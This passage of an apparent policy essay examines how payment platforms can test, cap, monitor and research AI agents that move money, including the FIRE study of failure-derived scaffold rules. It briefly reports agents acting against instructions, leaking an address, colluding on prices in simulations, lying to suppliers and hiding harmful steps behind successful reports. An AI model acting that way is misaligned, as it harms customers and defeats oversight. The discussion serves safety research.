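A platform could use this to decide when to launch, but tests seldom limit rare failures tightly enough for a busy platform. At a million payments a day, a limit of one in 10,000 still allows about 100 to fail in new ways on the first day, and it doesn't show how much each would cost. The calculation also works only if the platform knows how its test tasks differ from real ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that most companies deploying agents can't afford thorough tests of multi-step behaviour.

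Freezing the model version, the scaffold and the tools keeps old results valid for longer, and a small platform should probably do it whenever its supplier allows. But an agent's memory still grows with use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which presents views shared by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that an agent in operation may no longer behave as it did when its developers approved it. It cites work at Shanghai AI Lab on agents that learn from experience, in which specific incidents stored in memory weakened the agents' safety training.

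Live use also changes how other people and companies behave. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four large American institutions barred outside agents from moving money in one week of October. An agent that passed its tests on bank websites in September could have had its logins refused in October, and being blocked is a common trigger for misbehaviour. A test can copy real bills and prices, but it can't reproduce how banks, shops and thieves will respond to a product they haven't seen yet.

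If an agent spends from a separate account that can't borrow, the account can't lose more than it holds, whatever goes wrong. But a spending limit doesn't cover harm that happens outside the account. Agents have already accepted a sponsorship deal against instructions, given a stranger a home address and, in simulations, fixed prices with competitors. Limits on individual customers also don't cap the combined losses when one bad software update affects all of them.

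### Does studying failures prevent them?

The most direct evidence comes from *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026), which tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol, in order of rising price and ability) on 87 command-line tasks, such as setting up a server or repairing a database. Agarwal and Jain read the failed runs, grouped them by cause, and wrote rules that the scaffold applies when an agent reaches a situation that preceded earlier failures.

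In one task, the agent built a working server, checked that it responded and declared the job done. The server then shut down when the agent's session ended, so the automated marker found nothing running. When an agent tries to finish in this situation, the new rule adds an instruction to restart the server independently of the session and test it again. Most of the rules add a similar instruction to the model's context, and two block an action outright.

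With the rules, the share of tasks Sol solved in both of two runs rose from 64.4% to 73.6% (from 56 tasks to 64). The number it solved at least once rose only from 75 to 76, so the rules mainly helped it solve more consistently the tasks it could already solve. The result is encouraging but uncertain, because Sol's average success rate rose by 5.2 percentage points, and a change that large in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The rules also came from failures on the same collection of tasks, so they might help less on others.

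An agent might also improve just because an interruption made it look again. To check this, Agarwal and Jain ran a randomised comparison on Terra that included sham rules, which interrupted the agent at the same moments but gave only general advice to review its work. They made 28 attempts under each condition, on the 14 tasks that the real rules covered.

| Condition | Successful attempts out of 28 |
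|---|---|
| Real rules | 17 |
| Sham rules | 10 |
| No rules | 11 |
| Told to verify its work | 11 |
| Told to reconsider its solution | 12 |

The gap between real and sham rules would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The agents took the intended corrective step in 22 of 24 attempts with the real rules and 13 of 24 with the sham ones, which supports the result. Specific knowledge of how the agent fails seems to have helped, while general advice to be careful did not.

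Agarwal and Jain co-founded Failproof AI, which makes the software that applies these rules, so they benefit from a positive result. They have published their data for others to check. They didn't record the hours they spent writing rules, so the study doesn't show that writing them pays for itself. Sol's rules were broad, took effect on 81 of the 87 tasks and raised costs by 47.7%, while Terra's narrower set raised costs by only 0.9%.

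Nobody has repeated this with payments, but the scaffold could apply a similar rule by having an agent fetch a transfer's status from the bank before reporting that it has paid the rent. Agarwal and Jain warn that rules which make agents more persistent also increase the potential harm when an agent pursues a mistaken goal. For example, an agent required to keep trying until a payment succeeds could pay the landlord twice.

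### "Enforced limits are enough"

Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the American bank Truist, comes fairly close to this view. He points out in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that corporate treasury systems already give software limited, logged authority to move money. He expects consumer agents to need similar permissions and limits set by the bank, but doesn't claim that the model's behaviour will stop mattering. Robinhood goes further in practice. It relies on its limits instead of supervising outside agents, and leaves the customer with "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent".

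Engineers can inspect a limit line by line, which they can't do with a language model. A limit also works from the day they install it and will still work on next year's model, whereas a research project may find nothing. A platform with no daily cap would almost certainly prevent more losses by adding one than by spending the same money on a study of why its agent overspends.

But a platform has to choose the settings, and it can't sensibly decide between a $50 cap and a $500 cap, or judge whether its check for duplicates works, without knowing how its agent fails. Limits so low that the agent's behaviour hardly matters would also make the agent of little use. Raising the limits safely requires evidence from live use.

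### "Better models will remove the problem"

Part of this argument comes from RobertM, the LessWrong critic who disputed that larger models behave less coherently. RobertM did not claim that unpredictable behaviour will disappear, but other results point in that direction. Newer models broke far fewer rules in the Princeton airline tests, and in Anthropic's simulated jobs Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary that Mythos 5 often tried to cross. If a team spends six months studying one model's odd behaviour, the supplier may have replaced that model by the time the team finishes.

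The FIRE data show why a better model may not be enough. Without rules, Sol solved 56 tasks on both runs, compared with 44 for Luna, the weakest of the three models. But Sol also solved 19 tasks on only one of its two runs, compared with Luna's 16, so the stronger model had at least as many tasks on which success was a matter of luck. Agarwal and Jain conclude that upgrades and rules address different failures, although their evidence comes from one family of models. Newer models can also be worse in some respects, as GPT-6 Sol's lies to suppliers showed.

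A platform that keeps testing doesn't have to decide in advance whether the next model will be safer. If tests show that it is, the platform can raise its caps sooner.

### "Agents should read accounts but never move money alone"

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any transfer out of an account. He told CNBC on 14 October that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure this, IBTimes UK reports. The bank also wants customers to be able to trace money that an agent has moved, according to The Paypers.

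The strongest argument for his position is that much of a financial agent's value comes from reading and advising, while the hardest losses to reverse come from payments. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," Danny Lohrfink, a cofounder of Wealth.com, said in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. Approval usually takes a few seconds, and PYMNTS found that consumers want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase. Nik Pash would have had a chance to stop Lobstar Wilde from giving away its coins if a server had required approval. The Paypers also reports that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions.

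Human approval stops working when people stop reading the requests. Casper and Mindermann cite a Google DeepMind warning that attackers may deliberately wear people down until they approve things without looking. Even read access to an account is risky, because an agent can leak what it sees. Banning agents may also lead some customers, though perhaps not many, to share their passwords anyway. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Schwab's chief executive says the company blocks attempts from major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week.

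Besides the banks' interest in keeping cheap deposits, their own plans weaken the argument a little. JPMorgan is building a cash sweep, which moves idle money automatically, so it seems to object more to agents it doesn't control than to software that moves money.

Moynihan's rule makes good sense for wire transfers and first payments to a new recipient, but much less for a $25 bag of coffee bought on a card that allows chargebacks. Either way, the bank would have to study how often people catch a wrong payment on the approval screen, so the rule doesn't remove the need for research.

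### A research programme with conditions for stopping

Casper and Mindermann list several research priorities for agents in the economy:

- tests that predict reliability in real use
- real-time monitoring, with the ability to step in
- defences against prompt injection
- adversarial tests of many agents together
- ways to identify agents and trace their actions

The table sets out much of this as a programme for a payment platform. The numbers are illustrative, and each platform would have to set its own before launch.

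| Work | Measurable result | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Average loss per payment at each cap | Loss exceeds 5 cents per payment: return to the previous cap |
| Retesting after every change | Share of past incidents that recur in replays | Any costly failure recurs: withdraw the new version |
| Review of live runs | Unsanctioned actions per 3,000 randomly chosen runs | More than three: pause new customers and require approval for payments |
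| Tracing near misses | Share with a cause that replays confirm | A serious one has no explanation after 14 days: suspend that function |
| Simulating many agents | Largest share placing the same order within a minute; number of price agreements | More than 20%, or any price agreement: pause trading between or by these agents |
| Sharing incidents | Days from discovery to warning other platforms | Another platform reports a serious fault in the same model or tool: suspend its use until replays are clean |

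If the platform has to stop a function twice for the same reason, it should withdraw it. Stopping a function can also harm customers who rely on the agent to pay their bills, so the platform should give each of them a list of the payments still due.

**Staged release.** A platform can work out how much evidence it needs before raising a cap. Suppose it has seen n payments without a failure, the next cap is c dollars per payment, and it will accept an average loss of b dollars per payment. The failure rate is probably below 3/n, and each failure can cost at most c, so the average loss is probably below 3c/n. To keep that below b, the platform needs

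n ≥ 3c/b.

If b is 5 cents, the platform needs 3,000 payments without a failure before it introduces a $50 cap, 30,000 before a $500 cap and 300,000 before a $5,000 cap. It needs more if failures tend to occur together.

This calculation assumes that large payments go wrong as often as small ones, which may not be true. An agent with a $50 cap has not been tested on payments as large as rent, and thieves have little reason to attack it. At the start of each stage, the platform should require a person to approve the newly permitted payments, then relax this requirement as evidence builds up. Casper and Mindermann similarly argue that agents should earn autonomy by demonstrating reliability.

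*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends retesting an agent on past incidents, known attacks and invented edge cases whenever its model, its memory policy or the software around a tool changes. A new version that passes then goes through a "shadow" stage, where it handles real requests without acting on them, or a "canary" stage, where it handles a small share of real traffic. Engineers must be able to restore the old version quickly.

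One replay of each incident is not enough. A fault that appears in one run in ten has about a 4% chance of not appearing in 30 replays (0.9³⁰). Detecting a fault that appears in one run in a hundred with similar confidence takes about 300 replays.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends monitoring live runs with automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, and with regular expert reviews of sampled trajectories. Reviewers need the whole trajectory because the final result can look fine even when an earlier step caused harm. For example, Andrew's agent could have reported a successful gym booking without mentioning that it had cancelled someone else's place.

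Reviewers have to choose some runs at random, because alerts detect only what their designers thought to look for and can't show the overall rate of unsanctioned actions. If reviewers find six unsanctioned actions in 3,000 random runs, the true rate is probably between 0.07% and 0.44%. These records contain people's purchases and messages, so the platform should tell customers about the reviews and remove personal details where it can.

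It makes sense to start monitoring while an agent still fails often. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes an agent system for one type of financial audit. Monitoring revealed steps that failed the same way every time, and faulty connections between steps, before error detection was practical. The test was synthetic and covered only one system, but faults like these are easy to fix early.

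**Near misses.** A near miss is an action that would have caused a loss if a limit, a person or luck had not prevented it. Blocked payments are the easiest near misses to collect, and engineers can trace them with the same replays they use for actual losses.

Agents that are safe individually can still be unsafe as a group, so a platform should run hundreds of copies of its agents in a simulated market before letting them trade. It can't easily include competitors' agents, because companies may not want to share them. A regulator or industry body could run a neutral test environment where companies enter their agents without revealing how they work.

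**Sharing incidents.** Casper and Mindermann point out that competing aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data, and they think AI companies have a similar common interest. A platform could share its incident records, with customers' details removed, so that others could try to reproduce the faults.

### Who should pay, and what a small platform can leave to others

A platform should pay for research into its own agent, since it earns the fees and, if it reimburses customers, saves money when the agent fails less often. But small companies will find this much harder to afford. A programme that costs $300,000 a year works out to $1.50 per payment on a platform with 200,000 payments a year, and a tenth of a cent per payment on one with 300 million.

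A small platform can leave some of the work to its suppliers. Casper and Mindermann propose that model developers test their models against attacks before release, and that cloud providers supply isolated environments and automatic scans for security weaknesses. Model developers should also study how training produces particular behaviours, because outsiders rarely have the training data.

A small platform still has to test its own connections to banks and shops, set its own caps and review its own customers' runs. It can borrow rules from others, but it has to test them on its own model. In FIRE, the rule about servers also helped on two other versions of GPT-5.6, but the full sets of rules differed between versions. The platform should also ask its supplier for notice of model changes, and for access to the old version until it has finished retesting. If it can't do this much, it should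 keep its caps low and require approval for most payments.

Simulated markets and incident databases benefit every platform, including those that contribute nothing, so companies acting alone will probably spend too little on them. It would make sense to fund them with public money or a small industry levy. Casper and Mindermann call for more public and private investment in safety research.

### Research as an excuse for launching too early

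Promising to keep learning can make releasing an unfinished product sound responsible. Casper and Mindermann warn against "safetywashing", in which developers use safety to justify work that brings no net safety benefit. They also point out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If a platform launches an agent without a spending cap and then publishes a study of its overspending, it has used its customers to confirm a risk it already knew about.

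The platform should tell early customers that they are taking part in a trial, and cover losses from the agent's mistakes. Before launch, it should publish its conditions for stopping, and the decision to stop should rest with someone whose pay doesn't depend on growth. Casper and Mindermann note that some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks when their systems crossed earlier risk thresholds. A payment platform will be tempted to do the same the first time reviewers find, say, five unsanctioned actions when the limit is three. There may be good reasons to change the limit, but the platform should pause before debating them.
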